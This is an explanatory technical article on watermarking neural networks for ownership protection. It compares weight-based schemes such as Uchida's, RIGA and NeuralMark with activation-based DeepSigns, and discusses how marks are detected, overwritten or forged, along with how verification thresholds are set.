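# Watermarking neural networks through activations, gradients and recurrent hidden states

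## What a model watermark is and where it can be written

A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a neural network builds into it to recognise copies later. The mark is usually a string of bits, from a dozen or so to a few thousand, and reading it requires a key that the owner keeps private. Researchers took the idea from images, audio and video, where a publisher can hide a message in pixels or sound samples. The first schemes for neural networks hid the bits in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. A smaller group of schemes puts the bits in quantities that exist only while the network is processing an input: the outputs of its inner layers, the gradients of its error, or the running memory of a recurrent network.

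Model watermarking differs from content watermarking and fingerprinting. Content watermarking puts a statistical pattern into the text or images a model generates, which helps to trace the output but, as *SEAL* (2025) notes, does not protect the model. Fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, does not require the owner to change the model. It looks for traits the model already has, such as its answers to inputs near the border between two classes.

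### The owner, the copier and the verifier

Training a good network takes data, hardware and skilled people, but a thief can copy it by transferring a file. Some companies ship the whole model to their customers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* that only about 60% of providers protect their models with licences or encryption. Determined attackers can get past these protections, so owners want a way to recognise a stolen model.

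The typical copier described in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) may be a firm that bought a licence for one product and secretly uses the model in another, or someone who obtained the file and sells it. The copier has expertise and computing power but far less data than the owner, because anyone with that much data could train their own network. The copier succeeds only if the mark becomes unreadable and the model remains useful.

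A more recent paper, *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), presents a watermarking scheme for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. It assumes that the attacker has the architecture and all the weights and knows how the watermarking method works, but lacks the key and the exact version of the model from just before the owner marked it. An attacker with both the marked and unmarked versions could compare them and search for the difference.

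The third party is the verifier, who runs the owner's secret input through the suspect model and looks at what happens inside. This is called white-box reading, whereas in black-box reading the verifier sees only the model's answers to queries. White-box reading requires someone with the power to make a thief open the model for inspection, since a thief has every reason to refuse.

### Weights, activations, loss and gradients

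A network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. With that function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 5 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 4), so its output changes with the input even though its weights stay the same. The numbers that a whole layer outputs for one input form its activation map. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, also computes weighted sums, but it does so by sliding many small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture.

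During training, a loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Similarly, the input gradient is how fast the loss changes as each pixel of an input image changes. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, also has a hidden state, the vector it carries from one step to the next.

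A large network can hold a watermark because it has many more weights than its task needs. Very different settings of the weights give about the same accuracy, so an owner can steer training towards one that encodes a message.

### What a mark must withstand

Published lists of requirements differ in length and wording, but five requirements recur. The marked network must do its task as well as before, which most authors call fidelity. This is easier to achieve in a network than in a picture, because nobody looks at the weights for their own sake and only performance counts. The mark must survive changes to the model (robustness). It should be covert, meaning that people without the key can neither detect it nor read it. It should hold enough bits (capacity). Finally, a model without the mark must not appear to carry it, which *VertMark* (2026), a recent scheme for language models, calls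 reliability.

These demands conflict. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, draw fidelity, robustness and capacity as the corners of a triangle. The obvious way to make a bit robust without hurting accuracy is to spread it thinly over many weights, but that leaves less room for other bits.

Three tests of robustness appear in nearly every paper:

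- **Fine-tuning** continues the training, on the old data or on new data, without any regard for the mark.
- **Pruning** sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Honest users prune too, in order to fit a model onto a small device.
- **Overwriting** is always hostile. The copier runs the owner's own embedding method with a different key and different bits, hoping to scramble the first mark.

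Researchers score the outcome by the bit error rate (BER), the share of extracted bits that differ from the owner's. A BER of zero means every bit was read correctly, and the worst case is about 50%, because random guessing gets half the bits right. A BER is hard to interpret without the attacked model's accuracy, because pruning nearly all of a network removes the watermark but also ruins the model's accuracy.

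### A mark in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) published what they believed to be the first attempt to watermark a deep network, and most later schemes reuse its parts. To read the mark, the owner averages the filters of one convolutional layer position by position to get a single vector **w**. In the main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each, so **w** had 576 numbers. The owner uses an average because it does not depend on the order of the filters, which a copier can shuffle without changing any output by adjusting the next layer to match. The owner then multiplies **w** by a secret matrix A, which has one column of random numbers per bit. A product of zero or more gives a 1, and a negative product gives a 0.

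Writing the mark takes place during training. To the ordinary loss E₀ the owner adds an embedding loss:

E = E₀ + λ·E_R, with E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

Here bⱼ is the owner's j-th bit, and yⱼ is the j-th product after the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The number λ, 0.01 in the experiments, sets how strongly the watermark influences training relative to the task. The formula is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. Training usually adjusts the classifier to fit fixed data, but here the matrix is a fixed classifier, and training adjusts the network's weights until the matrix extracts the right bits from them.

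With 256 bits embedded in the layer during training, the network misclassified 7.97% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 8.04% without a mark. When Uchida and colleagues altered the weights of a finished network directly, the test error was 10.57% at the first setting that produced all the bits correctly. They also tried simpler keys that tied each bit to one averaged weight or to the difference between two. Those keys visibly deformed the histogram of the weights, while the random matrix left it looking normal. But Wang and Kerschbaum later detected the statistical traces of such marks, as Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025) recount in *DICTION*.

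Fine-tuning changed none of the watermark's bits, whether it used the same photographs or switched to CIFAR-10 from a different image collection. Pruning 65% of the layer's weights also caused no errors, and pruning 80% flipped 2 of the 256 bits.

Overwriting gave different results. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, tested it by embedding a second mark of varying length over a 256-bit original. The table gives the BER of the original mark afterwards, for layers with three different numbers of averaged weights.

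| Length of second mark | 576 weights | 1,152 weights | 2,304 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 30.9% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41.0% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| 1,024 bits | 51.1% | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| 2,048 bits | 52.7% | 50.7% | 35.5% |

In the smallest layer, a second mark of 1,024 bits erased the first completely. In the two larger layers, the test error stayed below 8% throughout, so the attack did not reduce the copied model's accuracy. However, the attack used the full CIFAR-10 training set, which the copier would not have under the usual threat model, where the copier has little data. The copier must also overwrite the right layer, though Nagai and colleagues point out that one could overwrite many layers at once.

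They also tried distillation, in which a network that starts with random weights is trained to imitate the marked network's answers. The BER was 54%, close to chance, as expected when the new network inherits none of the old weights. Riaño and colleagues exclude such imitations from their claims about their own, input-dependent mark.

The capacity of Uchida's method has a fairly sharp limit. According to Li and colleagues, it writes up to 1,024 bits into 576 averaged weights without error, 2,048 into 1,152, and 4,096 into 2,304. Doubling the payload in the two smaller layers produced bit error rates of 28% and 26%. This agrees with a classical result on linear classifiers. Each bit requires one weighted sum to have a particular sign, and M adjustable numbers can usually satisfy about 2M random requirements of this kind but not many more.

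Researchers continue to work on marks in the weights. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) writes several contributors' marks into one language model as it passes from one contributor to the next. Each bit is still the sign of a keyed sum of weights.

### Extract, then project

Bellafqira and Coatrieux noticed that white-box schemes share one skeleton, and they wrote it down as two functions. The first, Ext, extracts a vector of numbers from the model. The second, Proj, turns that vector into bits. Each uses its own part of the key:

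b = Proj(Ext(model, key), key)

To embed the mark, the owner trains the model with

E = E₀ + λ·d(Proj(Ext(model, key), key), b)

where d measures the distance between the extracted bits and the intended ones. During training, Proj ends in a smooth function such as the sigmoid, because a hard threshold gives the optimiser no slope to follow. The threshold returns when the owner reads the mark. In Uchida's scheme, Ext selects a layer and averages its filters, Proj multiplies by the secret matrix, and d is the embedding loss above.

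For example, suppose Ext returns the vector (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), and the key has the columns (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). The first product is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a 1. The second is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, which gives a 0. If the owner's bits are 1 and 0, the BER is already zero, but training continues because the embedding loss is still about 0.99. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 moves the vector to roughly (0.79, −0.38, −0.11), and the products become 0.90 and −1.17. The bits are the same, but the products are further from the threshold, so it takes a larger change in the vector to flip the bits.

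The same arithmetic works on a vector from any source. In a static scheme, Ext returns weights, while in a dynamic scheme it runs the model on chosen inputs, called the trigger set, and returns values it computes along the way. Aramoon and colleagues take input gradients at secretly chosen pixels and average them over images of one class. They then multiply the averages by a random matrix and threshold the result, as Uchida did with weights. In MeMark, Ext reads the electrical charge that selected spiking neurons have built up at selected moments. Proj needs no matrix because each neuron already has a firing threshold, and the bit is 1 if the charge has reached it.

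Besides a matrix, the key may now include the inputs, the layer, the neurons and the moment of reading. Someone who inspects the file without the right inputs never sees the carrier. But the owner can shape an activation or a gradient only by changing the weights that produce it, a point Li and colleagues make about dynamic marks in general. This limits how much the change of carrier can achieve by itself. The optimiser embeds the mark in the extracted vector by adjusting the weights, so a copier who alters those weights alters the vector too.

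### How many matching bits are enough

After an attack the owner may recover most of the bits but not all. An innocent model will match some of them by luck, so the verifier needs a threshold. The usual test treats each bit from an unmarked model as a coin flip. With 16 bits there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely outcomes. One matches the owner's string everywhere, 16 match it in 15 places, and 120 match it in 14. The chance of at least 14 matches is therefore

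(120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.2%

Aramoon and colleagues require the probability that an innocent model matches by chance to be below 0.3%. For a 16-bit mark, that means at least 14 bits must match, because allowing 13 would raise the probability to 1.1%. For longer marks they require 25 of 32 or 44 of 64. The tolerable error rate rises from 12.5% at 16 bits to 31% at 64, so a longer mark can provide stronger evidence even when a larger share of its bits is wrong. A limit of 0.2% is not very strict for an owner who tests many models, because among 500 innocent ones, one would probably match.

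The coin-flip assumption holds for any suspect model, provided the owner draws the bits at random and the model was made without knowledge of them. Each extracted bit then matches with probability one half. A random matrix has the same effect when the bits are not random. Uchida's experiments used a string of ones, but each column of the matrix was equally likely to have been drawn with all its signs reversed, which would have reversed the extracted bit.

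The argument holds only if the read-out does not depend on the owner's bits and the owner chooses the key before examining the suspect model. The first condition fails when the owner trains a network to produce those bits, as in DICTION. The second is necessary because Riaño and colleagues show that a key fitted after examining the model can pass verification.

Experiments agree with the theory in the cases they cover. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tests a black-box mark made of prescribed answers to 50 secret inputs. With ten possible answers, each input matches by chance with probability one tenth rather than one half, and requiring 11 matches keeps the rate of false claims below 1%. The binomial formula predicts a rate of 0.935%, and 36,000 trials on handwritten digits, with unmarked models or unrelated keys, gave 0.925%.

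Stricter thresholds are harder to check. Riaño and colleagues require 51 of 64 bits to match, which coin flips achieve slightly less than once in a million attempts. They tested 30,000 random keys on each of 21 networks, and none passed. In theory, those 630,000 readings should produce 0.6 passes, so the result fits the theory but cannot confirm so small a rate. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of marks in images, audio and video, likewise notes that its match counts are consistent with independent fair bits but cannot prove that the bits are independent and fair.

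### Several meanings of "dynamic"

Papers define "dynamic watermark" differently. Li and colleagues use the term for any mark read from the model's response to particular inputs, whether in its final output or its activation maps. *ChainMarks* (2025) follows that usage and warns that a dynamic watermark is not necessarily black-box. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) defines the term by the outputs alone.

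Bellafqira and Coatrieux first use "dynamic" only for marks in activation maps. A few pages later, they instead call marks static if an owner writes them directly into finished weights and dynamic if the owner inserts them during training. By that definition Uchida's scheme would be dynamic, but they list it as static again under the next heading. In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) count marks in activations as static in their introduction, but classify DeepSigns, the best-known activation scheme, as dynamic in their review of earlier work.

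The confusion matters when a paper claims to be the first or only dynamic scheme, because the claim may hold under one definition and fail under another. It is safer to classify schemes by where the watermark bits are. From here on, a *static carrier* is a quantity that does not depend on the input, chiefly the weights, and a *dynamic carrier* is one that exists only for a given input, including activations, gradients and recurrent hidden states.

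## Why input-dependent quantities might hide and hold a mark better than weights

Dynamic carriers were proposed because a copier can detect the mark in Uchida's scheme from the weights alone, and can erase it by writing another. A dynamic carrier might do better because the copier would also need the owner's secret inputs, and because a large network leaves much freedom in how its inner layers behave. However, designers of static schemes have since found defences against detection and overwriting.

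### The trace a mark leaves in the weights

To Nagai and colleagues, the histogram of the marked layer's weights looked normal by eye. But Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the mark changes the distribution. The standard deviation of the weights grows with the length of the message, so someone who copies the model can use it to detect the mark and estimate its length in bits.

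The embedding loss explains the widening. At each training step, it pushes the averaged weights **w** by an amount proportional to

Σⱼ (bⱼ − yⱼ) aⱼ

where aⱼ is the j-th column of the secret matrix. While the yⱼ are still near 1/2, each column enters the sum with a factor of about plus or minus 1/2. The columns hold independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, so the push from T bits has a standard deviation of about ½√T. That is 8 for a 256-bit mark and 16 for a 1,024-bit mark, before scaling by λ and the step size. The histogram can keep its bell shape while it gets wider, which the eye easily misses.

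The training algorithm also affects how visible the trace is. Uchida and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the steps weight by weight, so a weight with a small gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. In *Adam and the Ants*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020) used Adam to embed 256 bits in an image-denoising network, and the weights gathered in two spikes, one on either side of zero. They used λ = 1, a hundred times Uchida's setting, but stochastic gradient descent did not produce the spikes. Transforming the weights in blocks with a secret matrix reduced the distortion under Adam to a level comparable with stochastic gradient descent.

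Some recent marks are much easier to spot. In federated learning, several data owners train one model without pooling their data, and many schemes for this setting write the mark into batch-normalisation layers. These layers standardise each channel of numbers passing through the network, then multiply it by a learned scale factor. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2026), in *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers*, note that these factors normally stay positive and close to their starting values, but embedding a mark turns some negative.

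The attack sets all the factors in a layer to the same value and then retrains only the batch-normalisation parameters. It needs no real data, because the attacker can synthesise training images from statistics stored in the model. Across four networks, the bit error rate rose from 3–6% to 48–51%, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points.

A copier can look for a mark without knowing in advance which statistic to examine. In a property inference attack, the copier trains many networks with and without a mark, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *RIGA*, credit the attack to Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. For each scheme they examined, Wang and Kerschbaum trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks, and kept another 100 of each for testing.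 For Uchida's scheme on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This attacker has the owner's training data and exact architecture and knows which part of the network to examine. Wang and Kerschbaum call these assumptions overly strong, and someone who can train 2,048 versions of a model has little need to steal it. The experiment shows that the weights contain enough information to reveal a mark, but an ordinary thief may be unable to extract that information.

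### Why a second mark erases the first

Li and colleagues consider a mark secure if a copier can destroy it only by seriously damaging the model. Uchida's mark does not meet this standard, because Wang and Kerschbaum could estimate its length and then remove it by overwriting.

Suppose the second mark has T′ bits. Each column of the copier's matrix pushes the weights in a random direction, which also shifts the products that encode the owner's bits. By a rough calculation, the typical shift in a layer with M averaged weights is √(T′/M) times the size of the copier's own products. The damage therefore grows with the number of new bits and shrinks with the number of weights. The error rates that Nagai and colleagues measured after overwriting follow this pattern.

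Detection can also tell the copier which layer to overwrite, because the statistical trace appears in the marked layer.

### Secret inputs and spare capacity

A copier who has the file of a model marked by Uchida's method can average the filters of every layer and obtain the exact vector from which the owner reads the bits. The copier then lacks only the secret matrix. If the mark is in an input-dependent quantity, such as activations, the copier also lacks the inputs needed to read it. An owner who picks ten trigger images from a collection of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁰ possible sets, too many for a copier to try.

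The owner must still be able to shape the network's response to those images without making its answers worse. The spare capacity that makes room for a mark in the weights also helps here, because it lets the inner layers behave in different ways. For example, doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights that receive it changes the activation map but not the network's answer. *DeepSigns* (2018) used such freedom to write bits into average activations, and reported that the mark survived fine-tuning, compression and overwriting.

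### A dynamic mark also changes the weights

A dynamic mark also leaves a trace in the file, because the owner embeds it by adjusting the weights. The earlier neuron, with weights 2 and −1, outputs 5 for the input (3, 1). If the owner wants it to output 6 for that secret input, the smallest sufficient change adds 0.3 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second, since 2.3 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 6. The neuron still outputs 0 for (1, 4), but its output for the ordinary input (2, 1) rises from 3 to 3.7. Someone without the secret input could in principle notice a difference in the weights or in the responses to other inputs.

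Of the schemes tested in the property inference experiment in *RIGA*, DeepSigns changed the distribution of the weights least and was the hardest to detect, but the classifier still identified it with more than 90% accuracy.

It is unclear how much the secret inputs mattered in that test. Wang and Kerschbaum attribute the result to patterns in the weights, yet they describe training the classifier on each scheme's "watermarking features", which for DeepSigns are activations on the trigger set. They also assume that the attacker knows how to extract those features. If the classifier read activations, it relied on inputs that the owner is supposed to keep secret. The experiment would then show that someone with part of the key can detect the mark, which is a weaker result than detecting it from the model file alone.

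DeepSigns had a clearer advantage against overwriting. In the digit-recognition network, overwriting removed Uchida's mark but not DeepSigns' mark, even though both schemes use the same kind of secret matrix. Wang and Kerschbaum conjecture that DeepSigns' key is too complex for a random key to resemble it. But their usual overwriting attacker already knows everything except the part of the key that turns features into bits. If they gave the attacker the same knowledge here, only the matrix was secret in both schemes, so the secrecy of DeepSigns' trigger inputs cannot explain the difference.

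Sun and colleagues say that dynamic carriers make watermarks more covert and robust. But they also list searching for an abnormal distribution of activations as an attack, and they warn that marks in hidden activations cannot guarantee covertness. Both claims can be true if dynamic marks are harder to detect than static ones but still detectable.

### Hiding a static mark from a detector

RIGA is a static scheme that Wang and Kerschbaum designed to make marked weights look ordinary. It trains three networks together: the owner's model, a detector and an extractor. The owner's model minimises

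E₀ + λ₁·E_wm + λ₂·E_det

where E₀ is the task loss, E_wm is the embedding loss, and E_det is a penalty that is large when the detector recognises the model's weights as marked. In the experiments, λ₁ was 0.01 and λ₂ was 0.1.

The detector learns to distinguish the marked layer from the same layer in 500 unmarked networks. It receives the weights in sorted order, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Training alternates between improving the detector and adjusting the owner's model to fool it, as in a generative adversarial network.

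RIGA replaces Uchida's secret matrix with a three-layer network, called the extractor. Nagai and colleagues had suggested a deeper extractor to increase capacity, and RIGA can store a small colour logo as well as a string of bits. Because the extractor is trained along with the model, it could learn to output the owner's message whatever weights it receives. To prevent this, Wang and Kerschbaum also train it to produce random messages for the 500 unmarked networks.

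With the hiding penalty, property inference rarely exceeded 60% accuracy. Digit recognition was 97.80% accurate with a 256-bit mark and 97.92% without one. Adding a second mark of 256 or 512 bits caused no bit errors in the first in any of the three networks tested, even though the attacker knew the marked layer and had the training data. Aggressive fine-tuning could damage the mark, but by the time the bit error rate passed 15%, digit recognition accuracy had fallen to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

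The main drawback is the need to train 500 unmarked networks, which is feasible for a digit recogniser but not for a large model that takes months to train. A learned extractor also rules out the coin-flip calculation of false matches. As a check, Wang and Kerschbaum embedded the same logo in two models with separate extractors and applied the first extractor to the second model. The logo was barely recognisable, if at all, in the blurred image this produced, but one comparison cannot establish a false-match rate.

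The hiding penalty also works with DeepSigns, and it made that scheme's marks similarly hard to detect. Covertness therefore depends at least partly on whether the owner trains against a detector, which is possible with either kind of carrier.

### Choosing the weights with a hash

Other static schemes focus on robustness. Before training begins, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) set the weights that will hold the mark and make them large enough to survive later retraining. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) presents NeuralMark, which addresses overwriting and forging together.

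Forging Uchida's mark requires no change to the model. The forger chooses some bits and trains a matrix to extract them from the fixed weights, whereas the owner embeds a mark by training the weights with the matrix fixed. Yao and colleagues forged marks this way with a 100% match on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

In NeuralMark, the owner generates a random matrix K and passes it through a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The resulting 256 bits are the watermark, and they also determine which weights carry it. The owner repeats the bits along the weights of a layer, keeps each weight that falls beside a 1 and discards the others. After four rounds, about one weight in 16 remains. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups, multiplies the averages by K and trains the network until the products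 have the right signs.

The filter protects against overwriting because a copier with another key selects mostly different weights. If the two selections were independent, the copier would also select about one in 16 of the owner's chosen weights. The hash protects against forging because even a small change to K scrambles all the bits, so a forger cannot gradually improve a false key.

If the filter were secret but not derived from the hash, a forger could take a simple matrix, hash it to get bits, and then pick weights whose signs already match them. NeuralMark prevents this because the hash determines both the bits and which weights are used.

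The verifier accepts a mark only if at least 227 of its 256 bits match (a threshold of 88.29%). A random key would pass with a probability below 1 in 2¹²⁸. A threshold this strict makes sense because a forger can privately generate and test as many keys as their computing power allows.

To test overwriting, Yao and colleagues retrained a marked CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data while embedding a second mark. They varied the weight λ of the second mark's embedding loss and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives the original mark's BER and the network's accuracy for NeuralMark and Uchida's scheme.

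| λ of second mark | Learning rate | NeuralMark: BER | NeuralMark: accuracy | Uchida: BER | Uchida: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0% | 93.65% | 0% | 93.30% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0% | 93.53% | 5.5% | 92.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0% | 93.09% | 46.1% | 92.89% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 91.76% | 27.0% | 92.17% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.8% | 91.58% | 37.9% | 91.79% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 49.2% | 75.20% | 52.7% | 79.68% |

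A stronger second mark erased most of Uchida's mark but caused no errors in NeuralMark's. At a learning rate of 0.01, NeuralMark lost 20 of its 256 bits and still passed verification. A rate of 0.1 erased it but also lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

The evidence on forging is more limited. Yao and colleagues tested ten random false watermarks against NeuralMark, and these matched 48.6% of the bits on CIFAR-10 and 49.4% on CIFAR-100. This confirms that random guesses fail, but the claim that NeuralMark resists a cleverer forger depends on the argument about the hash.

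NeuralMark's evidence for covertness is a histogram in which marked and unmarked weights look almost identical. Uchida's mark passed the same visual check before Wang and Kerschbaum detected it, so NeuralMark still needs a test against a trained detector. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) warn in *SoK* that researchers have typically tested each robustness claim in isolation, against relatively few attacks.

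### The remaining advantage of secret inputs

RIGA and NeuralMark show that a mark in the weights can resist overwriting, and RIGA shows that it can also resist detection in small networks. The abundance of good solutions is no reason to prefer dynamic carriers either, since Uchida's scheme already relied on it to mark weights. This abundance also helps a copier, as in Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's removal attack, which resets part of the network and then finds another solution that performs the task without the mark.

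Secret inputs are the one advantage a purely static scheme cannot reproduce. They fit Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which requires a system to stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Someone who copies the model may know the method, the layer and all the weights, and still not know which activations to inspect.

How much secrecy the inputs add depends on how the owner uses them. Many schemes average activations or gradients over images from one class, so that the result does not depend on any single image. But a copier with other images of the same class can compute nearly the same average. With ten classes, the copier has ten averages to examine instead of 10⁴⁰ sets of images, and most of the protection again comes from the secret matrix, as in Uchida's scheme. Unusual trigger images would be harder to approximate, but the network's response to them may be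 less stable under fine-tuning, because ordinary training data does nothing to preserve it.

Secrecy also does not stop a copier who disrupts the network without looking for the mark. Fine-tuning changes the response to every input, including those the copier doesn't know. Structural attacks, such as inserting extra neurons, can do the same. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) tested such attacks against marks in weights.

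## Writing bits into average activations: DeepSigns

*DeepSigns* was, to the knowledge of Bellafqira and Coatrieux, the first scheme to write a white-box mark into a network's activations. Bita Darvish Rouhani, Huili Chen and Farinaz Koushanfar released it in 2018 and published a revised version with more tests in 2019. Like Uchida's method, it uses a secret matrix to turn a vector into bits, but the vector is the average activation map of a class of images instead of an average of weights.

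### Choosing the classes, the images and the matrix

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes and one of its hidden layers outputs M numbers. Each picture gives a point in M-dimensional space. In a trained network, pictures of the same class tend to land near each other, so the points form clouds. Rouhani and colleagues model these clouds as a mixture of Gaussians, one per class. DeepSigns writes the bits only into the centres of the clouds, so the clouds don't have to be exactly Gaussian.

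The owner picks a layer and randomly chooses one or more classes whose centres will carry the mark. The owner then sets aside a trigger set of training images from those classes. Rouhani and colleagues used about 1% of the training data, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The owner also draws a matrix A with M rows and N columns, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and N random bits for each chosen class. Two classes with 128 bits each therefore carry 256 bits in total.

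As with other marks in class averages, most of the secrecy comes from the matrix. There are at most 252 ways to choose a given number of classes from ten, and Rouhani and colleagues don't count the trigger images when estimating how many keys an attacker would have to search.

### Moving the centres, then the images

The owner fine-tunes the network with two losses added to the task loss E₀:

E = E₀ + λ₁·E_cluster + λ₂·E_bits

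E_cluster = Σ_{i∈T} ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σ_{i∈T, j∉T} ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

E_bits = −Σ_{i∈T} Σⱼ [bᵢⱼ ln Gᵢⱼ + (1 − bᵢⱼ) ln(1 − Gᵢⱼ)], with Gᵢⱼ = σ(μᵢ·aⱼ)

Here T is the set of chosen classes, μᵢ is the centre of class i, and fᵢ(x) is the activation map of an image x from that class. The vector aⱼ is the j-th column of A, and bᵢⱼ is the j-th bit for class i. Rouhani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01.

The first sum in E_cluster is small when the activations for images of a chosen class lie close to their centre, so training pulls them closer together. The second sum is subtracted, so training also moves the chosen centres away from the others. E_bits is Uchida's embedding loss with a centre in place of the averaged weights.

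Training adjusts the centres as well as the network's weights. E_bits moves a centre to where the matrix gives the right bits, and E_cluster changes the weights to bring the images' activations closer to that centre. The verifier later reads the average of these activations, so the mark works only if training has brought them close enough to the centre.

The strength of E_cluster should be chosen with some care, because the term's second sum can lower the loss without limit as the centres move further apart. The 2018 version of *DeepSigns* used a slightly different formula, which pushed the images themselves away from the other classes' centres. That version warned that a large λ₁ may reduce accuracy and that a very small one would not make the activations fit the assumed clouds.

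Bellafqira and Coatrieux found it unclear whether the owner should fine-tune on the trigger set alone. A network trained on only that 1% of the data may overfit, and they did see accuracy fall on new images. In their implementation, they therefore trained on all the task data and applied the watermark losses only to the trigger images. This preserved accuracy but reduced the number of bits they could embed.

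### One training step on one bit

Suppose a chosen class has the mean (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), the key column is (−1, 1, 0), and the owner wants to embed a 1. The projection is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, which the sigmoid maps to 0.354. Because this is below 0.5, the bit is read as 0, and its loss is −ln 0.354 = 1.04.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the mean is the sigmoid's error times the key column:

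(0.354 − 1) × (−1, 1, 0) = (0.646, −0.646, 0)

Training moves against the gradient. A step of size 1 takes the mean to about (−0.25, 0.45, 0.1), and the projection becomes about 0.25 + 0.45, or 0.69 with unrounded values. The extracted bit is now 1, and the loss falls to 0.41.

With λ₂ = 0.01, each step is a hundredth as large, and the bit takes a little over 50 steps to flip if nothing else affects the mean. In a real network, the task loss and the other bits also affect it. Each column of A involves nearly every activation in the layer, so a change that corrects one bit also shifts the projections for the others.

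### Reading the bits, and the problem of negative values

To read the mark, the verifier runs the trigger images through the suspect network up to the marked layer and averages the activation maps for each class. The verifier then multiplies each average by the matrix and thresholds the result to recover the bits, as in Uchida's scheme.

Verification requires only one pass through the network for each trigger image and about M × N multiplications per class. But the verifier sees the images and the matrix unless the owner uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Rouhani and colleagues treat the model as the owner's if the BER is zero in any marked layer.

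Bellafqira and Coatrieux noticed a flaw in DeepSigns that also appears in the worked example. The new mean starts with −0.25, but many layers end in ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, so the average of their outputs cannot be negative. Even the original mean, with its −0.2, could only come from sums taken before the ReLU. Rouhani and colleagues used ReLU in all their main test networks, so training could move a centre to a point that the images' average activations cannot reach.

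The scheme can still work, because the closest that a ReLU layer could get to the new mean is (0, 0.45, 0.1), whose projection of 0.45 still reads as a 1. The restriction matters more with many bits. M numbers can satisfy roughly 2M sign requirements, and keeping the activations from going negative uses up M of them. That leaves room for about M bits, so 512 neurons could in principle still hold a 128-bit mark. But E_bits does not move the centre towards an average that the layer can produce. Bellafqira and Coatrieux avoided this problem by reading the weighted sums before the ReLU, which can have either sign.

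### How the mark fared in the original tests

Rouhani and colleagues watermarked the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers. The first was a plain network for handwritten digits (MNIST) with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The other two, a small convolutional network and a wide residual network, classified the photographs in CIFAR-10. A residual network has shortcuts that carry numbers past some of its layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. The table gives the number of bits the researchers embedded for the accuracy and robustness tests and the most they reported the layer could hold.

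| Network | Bits embedded (N) | Accuracy without mark | Accuracy with mark | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, digits | 4 | 98.54% | 98.13% | 64 bits |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.47% | 80.70% | 128 bits |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.42% | 92.02% | 128 bits |

The mark lowered the digit network's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but the other two networks became more accurate. Rouhani and colleagues attribute the gains to the added losses, which disturb training slightly and can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. When they later fine-tuned the convolutional network without these losses, its accuracy fell back to between 77.5% and 78.9%, which is consistent with that explanation.

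**Fine-tuning** caused no bit errors in any of the three networks after 50, 100 or 200 passes through the training data, averaged over ten runs. The attack was long, since training from scratch takes about 300 passes, but mild, because it used the low learning rate from the end of the original training. Rouhani and colleagues argue that a copier who used a high rate would lose a lot of accuracy.

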